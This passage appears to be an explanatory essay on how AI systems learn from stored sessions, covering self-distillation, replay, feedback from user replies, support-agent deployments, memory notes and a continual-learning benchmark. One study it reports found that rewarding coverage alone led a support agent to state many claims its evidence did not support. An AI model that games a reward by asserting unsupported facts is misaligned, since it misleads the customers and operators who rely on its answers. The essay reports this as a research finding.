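Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, apply the idea to tasks that come with an expert's answer. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce that answer word for word. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, uses the same model in two roles. The student sees only the task and writes its own answer. The teacher sees the task and the expert's answer. At each token the student writes, the software compares the probabilities that the two assign to the possible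 next tokens, and it adjusts the student towards the teacher. In the basic version of the method, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = E[ log *π*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) − log *π*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ]

where *x* is the task, *c* is the expert's answer and *y* is the student's own attempt. The average is over the student's attempts, so the recording only provides a standard for judging them.

The teacher has to be better than the student for this to work. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the expert's answer in view. It could have simply copied the answer, so the researchers read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them sound.

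Another experiment tested whether the method could teach a model new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and only 9% after training on the raw text of the articles. A model with the right article in its context scored 91%, so for plain facts, providing the right text worked about as well as the best training. On questions that approached the facts indirectly, the method scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

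In another experiment, the team taught one model three skills in a row. With self-distillation it kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill once training moved on. A student trained on its own attempts learned more than one trained on answers the same teacher had written in advance. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. On a science test, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better.

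These experiments all relied on expert answers, but a backlog consists mostly of an older model's answers, some of which are wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues left learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use re-runs mainly to prevent forgetting. They train a model on eight tasks in turn, including summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and simplifying German news. After each task, the newest checkpoint answers some prompts from earlier tasks again. The software scores the answers, keeps the best ones and mixes them into the training data for the next task. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when replayed examples made up 1% of the training data. The last column is the average change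 in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence.

| Method | Average score at the end | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no replay | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Replay of old prompts with their correct answers | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| On-Policy Replay, scored by the task's own measure | 65.5 | −2.3 |
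| On-Policy Replay, scored by the model's confidence | 65.1 | −2.1 |

Self-distillation forgot least but scored only 27.8 on meeting summaries, compared with 59.7 for replay of correct answers. Chen's team attributes this to the teacher passing its own made-up details on to the student. But the team describes the method as an extra term added to ordinary fine-tuning, which differs slightly from what Shenfeld's team published, so the comparison may be unfair to self-distillation.

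On-Policy Replay helps most when a developer has few old examples. When Chen's team raised the share of replayed examples to 10%, plain replay scored 66.1 and On-Policy Replay scored 65.9, though On-Policy Replay still forgot less. A developer with years of stored sessions has plenty of old prompts, but those sessions often lack the correct answers that plain replay used, so the developer might have to re-run the prompts anyway.

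Replay needs a good way to score the answers. When the researchers replayed the model's worst answers, it forgot more than it did with plain replay (−3.5 against −1.4). Scoring answers by the model's own confidence worked nearly as well as the proper measures on average, but on one arithmetic task the model scored 59.6 against 67.7 because wrong answers with high confidence got through. Chen's team also says that replay strengthens existing abilities and does not create new ones. It would protect old skills while a model learned from a backlog, but the new skills would have to come from somewhere else.

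### When nobody can run the task again

A re-run needs a starting point the developer can restore, an environment that responds to whatever the new model does, and some way to score the result. Software projects usually have all of these, so Cursor can train Composer in simulation. If each task took half an hour, 10,000 copies of the model could redo 100,000 old tasks in five hours.

A conversation can't be replayed in this way beyond the first reply. Suppose a user asked an old model for a letter to her landlord, then complained that it was too long. If the new model writes a short letter, her complaint no longer applies, and nobody knows what she would have said instead. The developer could have a language model play her part, but the new model would then learn to write letters that suit the simulation. The same problem arises with a sales negotiation or a repair visit, because the outcome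 depended on people and events that a computer can't recreate.

The old complaint can still teach something about the old letter. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use it without re-running anything. Their software goes through a recorded answer token by token and works out how likely the new model would be to write each token, first without and then with the user's next message in view. The training signal for token *i* is the difference:

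*Aᵢ* = log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) − log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token *i*. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the assistant says yes and adds an explanation, and the user objects. The model assigns the explanation's tokens a lower probability when it is given the objection, so those tokens get negative values and training makes the model less likely to write them.

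The team trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had written the answers. This is similar to a developer training on a backlog of recorded conversations, since the answers came from another company's models. All four models improved at following instructions and on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard maths and coding prompts.

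These modest gains from a small archive show that *u* is above zero for ordinary chat. Measuring how far above would require training the same models on the same number of fresh conversations of their own. The researchers call their training objective biased because the archive lacks the probabilities the old models gave each token, which are needed to correct for those models' tendencies. A company that had kept its old model could calculate them by running that model over its own logs. Chats are also short, whereas in a long agent session one complaint would again have to serve as feedback on hundreds of steps.

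Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train a model on the next message in live sessions. A second model reads the user's reply and scores the previous answer as good, bad or unclear. If the reply contains a correction, it also writes a short hint. As in self-distillation, the model in training acts as its own teacher: the version that sees the hint teaches the version that doesn't. Poor hints make the teacher differ so much from the student that training becomes unstable, so the software writes several hints and picks the one that keeps the two closest.

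Wang's team tested this on three users, all played by a language model. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The team counted how many sessions passed before the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row. When each user had a separate model, training the weights took 15.0 sessions on average, and two systems that store notes in memory took 15.1. When all three users shared one model, training the weights took 10.3 sessions, and the note-based systems took about as long as before.

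In this test, private learning in the weights was no faster than keeping notes, and pooling made it faster. The result also makes the backlog of old sessions less important for simple preferences. Someone who uses an assistant every day would get through ten or fifteen sessions in about two weeks, so the wait would be short even if the old sessions taught nothing. The preferences in the test were simple enough for a program to check, such as whether a comment contained a warm phrase. Learning a client's business would take much longer.

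### Sessions without a reliable verdict

Kleine Buening's team began with about 20,000 conversations and set aside 6,000 because the user never wrote a second message. Even when users did reply, their replies may be misleading. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how much damage misleading feedback can do. Kongsilp had small language models do 30 simulated tasks a day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. He ran 127 simulations, each covering between two weeks and a year of work, and varied the judge.

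One judge was a separate small model that saw the user's reaction but not the work. In a shopping task, it mistook politeness for approval when users had given up, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night. In a customer-service task, the customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had changed their booking or account. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the sessions it accepted as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week lives in the shopping task, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

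A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models stayed close to the level of models that learned from the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work, because so few sessions passed this check. Kongsilp used very small models and simulated users, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial product. Strictness would probably also matter less to a developer with a large backlog of sessions. If a judge accepted only one session in twenty, 100,000 stored sessions would still yield 5,000 lessons, far more than a model doing 30 tasks a day could collect in two months.

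Old sessions have another advantage over new ones, because problems the user couldn't see at the time may have since come to light. A customer may have called back a week later about the same booking, or a programmer may have deleted the agent's code after a month. A developer who can match these events to the sessions that caused them can score old sessions more accurately than recent ones.

### Forgetting what the model already knew

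Even a well-scored backlog can do harm if the developer trains on all of it indiscriminately. Shenfeld and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on a single new skill lowered a model's scores on general tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. Chen and colleagues explain the danger with a bound from earlier research. For small updates, the loss of skill on old tasks is at most about

*C* · E[ KL( *π*ₙₑw ‖ *π*ₒₗd ) ]

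KL measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The average is over prompts from the old tasks, and *C* is a constant that depends on the model. A model that gives nearly the same answers to old prompts as before can't have forgotten much. Training on another model's answers tends to move the probabilities a long way, because the model being trained would seldom have written those answers itself. Training on its own good answers moves the probabilities less, which is why replay and self-distillation both help.

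Limiting this movement also limits learning. *iSDFT* (2026), a later variant of self-distillation, describes the original as the extreme case in which the student tries to match the teacher completely. It lets a developer set how much of the teacher's influence to pass on. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also finds a trade-off between accuracy on one task and keeping earlier knowledge. In its theory, self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning differ little on a single task, although Shenfeld's team measured gaps of four to seven points in their science test. A developer who trained a model on years of sessions for one release would face this trade-off all at once.

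The backlog does avoid one kind of forgetting. A model that learns from experience as it arrives may learn to handle tax questions in April, then lose that skill while learning holiday bookings in July. With a backlog, a developer can shuffle the sessions and train on all of them together. Chen's team used joint training on all eight tasks as the upper limit for their comparison, since a model trained on one task at a time would not normally be expected to beat it.

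## A customer-support assistant built from stored conversations

The experiments with recordings mostly used games, simulations and benchmarks. Customer support offers a test in a real workplace, because support departments store their chats, the same problems come up every day, and the records often show whether the customer got an answer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 support workers at a large American software company as the company gave some of them an AI assistant trained on stored chats.

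### From old chats to suggested replies

The company sells business software to small firms in the United States. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer written questions about payroll, taxes and locked accounts. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, and the worker spends most of that time diagnosing the problem.

An outside AI company built the assistant from GPT-3. It fine-tuned the model on a large set of chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. Further training favoured replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right documentation. From these examples, the model could pick up habits of good support workers that are hard to write down as rules, such as asking more questions before offering a solution.

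During a chat, the assistant shows the worker suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The worker decides what to send. If the assistant has too little training data on a topic, it suggests nothing.

### A staged rollout

The company tried the assistant on a few workers in August 2020 and extended it over the following autumn and winter. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people could teach it. In an average team, the share of workers with access went from 5% in October to 70% in January, so colleagues who did the same job got the assistant in different months. The researchers used this to separate its effect from everything else that was changing, with the equation

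*y*ᵢₜ = *δ*ₜ + *α*ᵢ + *β* AIᵢₜ + *γXᵢₜ* + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of problems worker *i* solved per hour in month *t*. The term *δ*ₜ captures anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and *α*ᵢ captures lasting differences between workers. *X*ᵢₜ is how long the worker had been in the job, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker had the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the assistant's effect.

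The estimate of *β* was 0.30 problems per hour, a 15% increase over an earlier average of 1.97. Workers finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, while the share of problems solved and customers' ratings barely changed. Managers chose who got the assistant, and the workers they chose were already somewhat faster than the rest, but the term *α*ᵢ should remove most of that difference. Four other statistical methods gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.58, so it is clearer that there was a gain than how large it was.

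### How much came at once

The monthly results look much more like a sudden gain than a gradual one. Problems solved per hour rose substantially in the first month and slightly further in the second, then stayed level for the rest of the study.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured chat length by week. The table gives the change in minutes from the week before the worker got the assistant, when the average chat across the study took about 42 minutes. The last column covers chats during technical failures, when the assistant was down.

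| Weeks since the worker got the assistant | Assistant working | Assistant down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −4.2 | −2.4 |
| 6 | −4.3 | −7.8 |
| 8 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| 10 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| 12 | −3.5 | −2.0 |

The middle column shows that workers got about 86% of the largest time saving (4.1 of 4.8 minutes) in the first week. But this comparison counts time from when a worker gets access, and by then the AI company had already labelled the chats, trained the model and run a pilot.

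The rollout also provides a rough test of how much new chats improved the assistant. The AI company updated it with new data at most once a month, so workers who joined late started with a version that had learned from more recent chats. Their first-month gains were similar to those of workers who joined early. A few months of new chats therefore made no measurable difference to a model that had already learned from the stored ones. However, the rollout was short, and those chats may have been a small addition to a large store.

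Some effects took time. Customers' messages became friendlier immediately, but requests to speak to a manager fell gradually, eventually by almost a quarter. Workers also used the assistant more over time. Those who followed fewer than 20% of its suggestions in the first month had increased that share by more than half by the fifth.

### Beginners, veterans and outages

The average gain was 15%, but it varied widely between workers. Those in their first month solved 0.71 more problems per hour with the assistant, and those with one to twelve months of experience solved between 0.34 and 0.39 more. For workers with more than a year, the gain was 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no measurable gain.

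New workers solved about 1.8 problems per hour at first, whether or not they had the assistant. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5, while those with it took two months and passed 3 after five. On many measures, workers with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months and no assistant. This comparison is less rigorous than the main estimate because managers' choices and the high turnover in support jobs could both affect who appears in each group.

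The outages show whether the workers had learned anything themselves, because workers who were only copying suggestions should have returned to their old speed whenever the assistant failed. In the first few weeks they roughly did, though the estimates are noisy. From the sixth week on, their chats were 2 to 9 minutes shorter even during outages. The improvement was concentrated among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret it as lasting learning.

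The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because outages were rare and might have coincided with unusual chats. In the outage comparison, chats had also been getting shorter before the assistant arrived, by about two minutes over ten weeks. If the interpretation is right, the model gained its skill at once from the backlog, and people then took a month or more to learn it.

### The ceiling on copying

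Copying the best workers limits how good the assistant can get. In its simplest form, training on weighted examples adjusts the model's weights *θ* to make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *θ*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a stored chat up to some point, *y*ᵢ is the reply the worker wrote next, and *π* is the probability that the model gives that reply. The number *w*ᵢ is larger for successful chats and for the best workers. Training rewards the model only for replies that workers wrote, even when a better reply was possible.

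A model trained this way can still outperform every person it copies. Suppose one worker solves 90% of payroll problems and 60% of banking problems, and a colleague does the reverse. If both kinds are equally common, each worker solves 75% overall. A model that copies the better worker on each kind would solve 90% overall, but could not exceed that by copying alone. This limit did not apply to the Atari agents that beat the player in their recordings, because they had learned from the points each move earned.

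Pooling many workers' conversations may explain why the assistant helped most with fairly rare problems. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, which any worker soon gets used to. The assistant shortened those chats by about 10%, and chats on moderately rare subjects by 14%. A single worker seldom sees the moderately rare subjects, but the chats of thousands of workers contain plenty of examples. The assistant had fewer examples to learn from for the rarest problems, and it shortened those chats by 11%.

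The most skilled workers handled slightly more chats per hour with the assistant, but they solved a slightly smaller share of the problems and got slightly lower ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these workers or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer-service field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI assistance disrupted the work of top performers. At Alibaba, the assistance improved the conversations but not how well the underlying problems got solved.

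These results don't show how good the assistant was on its own, because the study measured only people working with or without it. An assistant exactly as good as the best worker would add nothing to that worker's performance, yet it would be a very good support agent by itself.

Copying can also make later experience less useful. The best workers adopted the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, and their chats went back into the training data. As they rely on the assistant more, they may invent fewer new solutions for the next version to learn. The wording of the strongest and weakest workers also grew more alike, from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. New chats therefore contained more of what the model had already suggested.

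### Support agents that act alone

The workers used only 38% of the assistant's suggestions, so they filtered out many of its mistakes. An AI agent that talks to customers alone needs another filter. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the technology company T-Tech. Software logs what support staff do on screen, usually for at least a week, and a small language model learns to predict the next action. The model makes suggestions, which staff accept or correct. A second model learns from these reactions to estimate how likely an action is to be right. The system carries out an important action on its own only if the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise hands the case to a person.

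New procedures reach this stage within about two weeks. The system completed 45% of sessions without help, and staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds with no significant loss of accuracy. The stored conversations alone would not have been enough to achieve this. After training on 170,000 logged examples, the model chose the right action 71.3% of the time on ordinary records, but only 14.9% in cases where staff had rejected its suggestions. Adding 40,000 corrections from one week of use raised accuracy on the rejected cases to 25.7% and left accuracy on ordinary records almost unchanged.

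The corrections covered the new model's own mistakes, which older logs could not contain. These corrections made up 19% of the combined data, close to the share of fresh play that substantially narrowed the gap in the Atari experiments. They were also noisy, since about 37% of rejections came from staff preferences or optional steps. Borovkov and colleagues also retrain on a moving window of recent data because procedures and screens change. In the American study, the product and its problems were fairly stable, so old chats stayed useful longer.

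Old answers can also rely on information the agent doesn't have. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for questions about T-Tech's referral bonuses. Human staff could see customer records that the agent could not. When the team checked 8,680 factual claims in old replies against the agent's own sources, it could fully verify only 74.8%. An agent trained to copy the others would learn to state facts it had no way of knowing. Even after a model rewrote the replies to keep only supported claims, an agent trained on them met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on new answers that GPT-5.5 wrote to the stored requests.

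The team's final method had its model answer old requests again, with saved copies of the customer records. Apart from some adjustments, the reward for an answer was

*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*)

where *p* is the share of its claims that the evidence it looked up supports, and *c* is the share of the human reply's verified claims that it covers. An answer with no unsupported claims that covers half of the human's points earns 0.65. If half of its own claims are unsupported, it earns 0.325. In an earlier trial, the team rewarded coverage alone, and a judge flagged 76.7% of the resulting answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. With the final reward, the figure was 8.6%.

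In an eight-day live test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the older scripted bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours, so the agent was probably not just ending chats early. In an earlier trial, a version also rewarded for matching the human staff's standard replies closed 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the version without that reward, although a judge had usually preferred its answers for how well they matched those replies. In the same trial, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% without any training on the company's chats. Training on the stored conversations mainly let a smaller, cheaper model keep up with GPT-5.5. The conversations also improved the agent's notes, because checking the old replies exposed missing rules, and its knowledge base grew from 34,000 tokens to 47,000.

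AI agents can still trail human experts on harder work. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), the agent that helped customers with overdue loans scored 23.6 points below expert staff on a measure of customer satisfaction. An AI agent also misses useful lessons when it leaves a conversation it can't handle. *Help Without Being Asked* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that stays in the chat after a human takes over, which gives it a chance to learn from cases that AI agents usually miss.

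Few of these studies follow an agent's performance over time. The T-Tech referral test lasted eight days, followed by about five weeks of monitoring, which is too short to show a learning curve. *OpsAgent* (2025) comes closer, though its system diagnoses computer faults at Lenovo rather than talking to customers. The system's accuracy on a fixed test rose steadily as it learned from more incidents after deployment. Over 53 days in service it handled 10,492 incidents and diagnosed 84% correctly, improving most clearly on complex faults that kept recurring. In customer support, *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports that collecting staff feedback during live chats cut the time between model updates from months to weeks. Frequent updates matter most where products and policies keep changing, because stored chats don't cover the latest changes.

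## Assistants that remember past sessions

Most of the systems described so far needed a training run before they could use stored records. An assistant that relies on memory files can use old sessions without one, as soon as software can search or summarise them. A backlog of sessions should therefore be most likely to produce a sudden gain in these assistants, if it can do so anywhere.

### ChatGPT gains access to old chats

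OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, made up of details a user asked it to remember and details it picked up by itself, such as that she owned a coffee shop. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well, according to an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). For someone who had used ChatGPT since its launch in November 2022, more than two years of chats became available at once.

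OpenAI first released the memory upgrade to paying subscribers outside the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, as Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported. In June, free users got a lighter version that referred only to recent conversations.

It's much less clear that the answers got better. OpenAI promised responses that would "feel more relevant and tailored to you", which is a claim about personalisation, and gave no measurements. It also wrote that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more a person uses it, so it expected some of the gain to build up over time. Some users did not want the personalisation at all, including Willison (2025), who complained about it within six weeks in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*.

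When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's memory system in 2026, it described its tests in *Dreaming*. The company checks whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and accounts for the passage of time, for example by no longer recommending restaurants in Singapore once the user has flown home. OpenAI reports that the new system improved on all three, but it ran the tests itself, and none of them measures whether ChatGPT writes better essays or programs.

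Sometimes personalisation does produce better work. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what she needs to buy for automatic flash exposure in her underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves her to work out which products are compatible. With memory, it has a record of her camera, housing and flashes, so it can name a suitable trigger. The answer adds that this trigger won't give automatic exposure with her other flashes. The second answer is more useful, but she could have had it without memory by typing her equipment into the question, so much of the gain is that she doesn't have to type it.

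OpenAI says its 2025 system brought a sudden improvement in personalisation but could not work without the list of saved memories. The 2026 system can work without that list. Both times, a better method produced gains from chats that OpenAI already held.

### From a session to a note and back

With a text memory, software writes a note, stores it, retrieves it in a later session and puts it in the context for the model to read. Any of these steps can go wrong.

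Writing memories is hard because the model has to predict what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) opens with Kierkegaard's remark that people understand life backward but have to live it forward. Suppose a client mentions in March that her office is moving, and in June an agent sends a contract to the old address. An agent that took notes in March might have left out the move, but software that reads both transcripts in July can identify it as important. A backlog of transcripts gives the software the benefit of hindsight when it writes memories, just as it does when it scores old sessions.

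An assistant can keep its memory in a list, a database or a set of files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps notes as ordinary files, which Claude searches and edits with the commands it already uses for programming. Several agents can share one store, so each can use what the others have learned without any training. Developers can export the files, so a firm that changed AI suppliers could take its notes as well as its logs.

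Software can load all of its notes or search for the relevant ones. A common search method turns each note and the current request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. This fails when a useful note doesn't resemble the request. If a user asks an agent to send the March figures to a client, the search may miss a note recording that the client's accountant no longer works there.

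Outdated notes can mislead an assistant. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an experiment in which facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that added notes but never changed or removed them scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Reading a large backlog carelessly could therefore make an assistant worse, because more of the facts in older sessions have changed.

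### How quickly the notes fill up

Notes that the model always sees take up room in its context. If the context holds *C* tokens, the day's work needs *W* of them, and the agent does *n* tasks a day and writes *t* tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the remaining room in

(*C* − *W*) / (*n* × *t*) days.

Suppose a model has a context of one million tokens and keeps half of it free for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, which is generous for most tasks. At 100 tokens per task, the notes would take 500 days to fill the same space. A context of two million tokens, with 500,000 still kept free, would hold 150 days of the longer notes.

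The same limit applies to a backlog. At ten tasks a day and 250 working days a year, three years of work comes to 7,500 sessions. At 1,000 tokens each, the notes would take 7.5 million tokens, or 15 times the room available. To fit, the software would have to cut each session's notes to about 50 words. That may be enough, because many sessions teach the same thing and their notes can be merged. But the backlog could fill the memory on the first day, and from then on each new lesson would have to replace or shorten an old one. Gains from memory would then arrive early and level off, unless the notes kept getting better.

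Agents can get around the limit by keeping short notes in the context and longer documents on disk that they open when needed. For example, a one-line note might point to a firm's tax instructions, which could be as long as a book. The store can be any size, but the agent has to know when to look something up. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, an article about Anthropic's research in the Chinese outlet DoNews, says that Anthropic tested its memory system on 350,000 internal documents totalling about 420 million tokens. That is about 840 times what would fit in the half-million-token space.

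Filling all the available room with notes may be a mistake, because Yang reports that a large set of preloaded notes also makes a model worse at following instructions. Anthropic had several models play *Pokémon Red*, a video game with eight badges to win. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, recorded every battle, item and character. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files, spent much of its effort searching them and had won one badge. The later Claude Fable 5 kept nine files on strategy, plans and rules it had checked, and won four badges. The later model would probably have played better even without notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shorter notes helped.

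### Agents that reread their own sessions

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the name "dreaming" for a process that reviews stored sessions and rewrites the notes. Anthropic's version is for companies that build their own agents on Claude. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced it in May as a research preview, an early version that customers have to request.

As Anthropic's *Dreams* explains, a developer supplies the existing notes and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude reads them, merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated ones and adds patterns it finds across sessions, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one untouched, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Each run takes a few minutes to a few hours, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions.

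By these figures, reading the 7,500 sessions in the example above would take roughly 75 runs. If each run started from the previous run's notes, the whole job would take about half a day at ten minutes per run, or about six days at two hours per run. Either is far shorter than the three years the sessions took to accumulate.

The reported effects are large, but they come from Anthropic's customers. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, said its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests once they used dreaming. The agents had learned, for example, how to get around problems with particular file types. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, they must have been failing at least about five sixths of the tasks before. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, reported 97% fewer errors on first attempts and 27% lower costs after its agents began using Anthropic's memory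 files. Wisedocs, which checks documents, said verification became 30% faster.

None of these companies published how many tasks it measured or how soon the gains came. The gains may be so large because the same obstacle had blocked many tasks. If an agent fails whenever a task involves a certain kind of file, a two-line note on how to open it fixes all those tasks the next time they come up. Such a gain arrives at once but happens only once per obstacle, and a firm whose agents already handled the files would gain much less.

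Dreaming can also correct the notes. In another *Pokémon* run that Yang describes, Claude wrote down the wrong position for a building, trusted the note and kept falling into the same trap. Dreaming compared the notes with the original log, found the mistake and rewrote the note, and Claude went on to clear that part of the game. A firm that saves only the notes and not the log can't repair them later or have a better model rewrite them.

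### Continual Learning Bench

Vendors' reports don't show how an agent's performance changes from one task to the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this with six sequences of 12 to 120 tasks. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can learn only by doing the tasks. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that earlier tasks helped with later ones.

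In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and its score is the share of those searches it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer searches on later questions. Halfway through, the benchmark renames the tables and reformats some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

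A strong model could score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its history and once with its memory wiped before each task. They measured the gain as

*g* = (*r*ₕ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

where *r*ₕ is the average score with history, *r*₀ the average score without it and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible average. If a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. Because *r*ₕ covers the whole sequence, a system that learns the pattern early gets a higher gain than one that learns the same pattern late.

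The table compares the memory methods when they used the same model. GPT-5.4 is from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from Anthropic.

| Method | What the agent can see in the next task | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | everything so far | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0 | the ten stored notes closest to the task | 20.2% | – |
| Coding agents (Codex, Claude Code) | the history, which software shortens as it grows | 14.6% | 23.9% |
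| ACE | a playbook that the system updates after each task | 8.6% | – |
| Notepad | notes that the model rewrites as it works | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Keeping the whole history beat ACE, a dedicated memory system that also cost more than three times as much to run with the same model. Another memory system, Mem0, matched the full history with GPT-5.4, so the results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 scored 22.4% against 18.9% for the full history. The leaderboard's scores for the same systems differ somewhat from the paper's, and its 15.6% for the notepad with GPT-5.4 is twice the paper's figure. With only five runs per system, the order of the closer methods is uncertain.

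Whether scores kept rising depended on the task. Asawa and colleagues plotted Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores when it had its full history. When it forecast furniture sales, its score had risen by the third of 12 forecasts and then held steady. In the database sequence, the history mainly prevented failures. Without it, the score often fell to zero. Three sequences showed almost no gain at any point: fixing faults in one software project, playing 120 hands of poker against an opponent with predictable habits, and estimating patients' survival from a series of clinical studies.

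Performance improved steadily in only one sequence. The agent received 90 radio scans and had to work out which channels transmitters were using, including silent ones. The benchmark introduced the channels in stages. Five dominated the first 30 scans, four more began to appear in the next 30, and all 13 were active only in the last 30. The agent could hardly have learned about a channel before a transmitter used it. An agent given all 90 scans at the start could have identified all the channels at once.

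*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests agents that act in a simulated physical world. They practise basic tasks and then attempt harder ones that combine the same skills. Experience with the basic tasks helped substantially, but more experience did not consistently help more.

These results fit an early plateau better than a long climb, but the sequences are short. A firm's agents might do more tasks in a week than the longest sequence contains. The tested models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. According to Yang, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 filled its notes on the database task with unchecked guesses. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model to test its guesses and record the ones that held up, and the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained much more from their notes. Those are Anthropic's own tests, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard doesn't include the newer models. If Anthropic's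 results hold up, how much can be learned from a backlog of old sessions depends on the model that reads it, and each new model would be able to use more of the same backlog.

### The saxophone argument

Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough. In his saxophone example, each student in a line tries the instrument for one session and leaves notes for the next student, who has never played. Patel argues that no set of notes would let the last student play well on his first try, however long the line is. He thinks the experience has to go into the brain at some point, and he expects the same to be true of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

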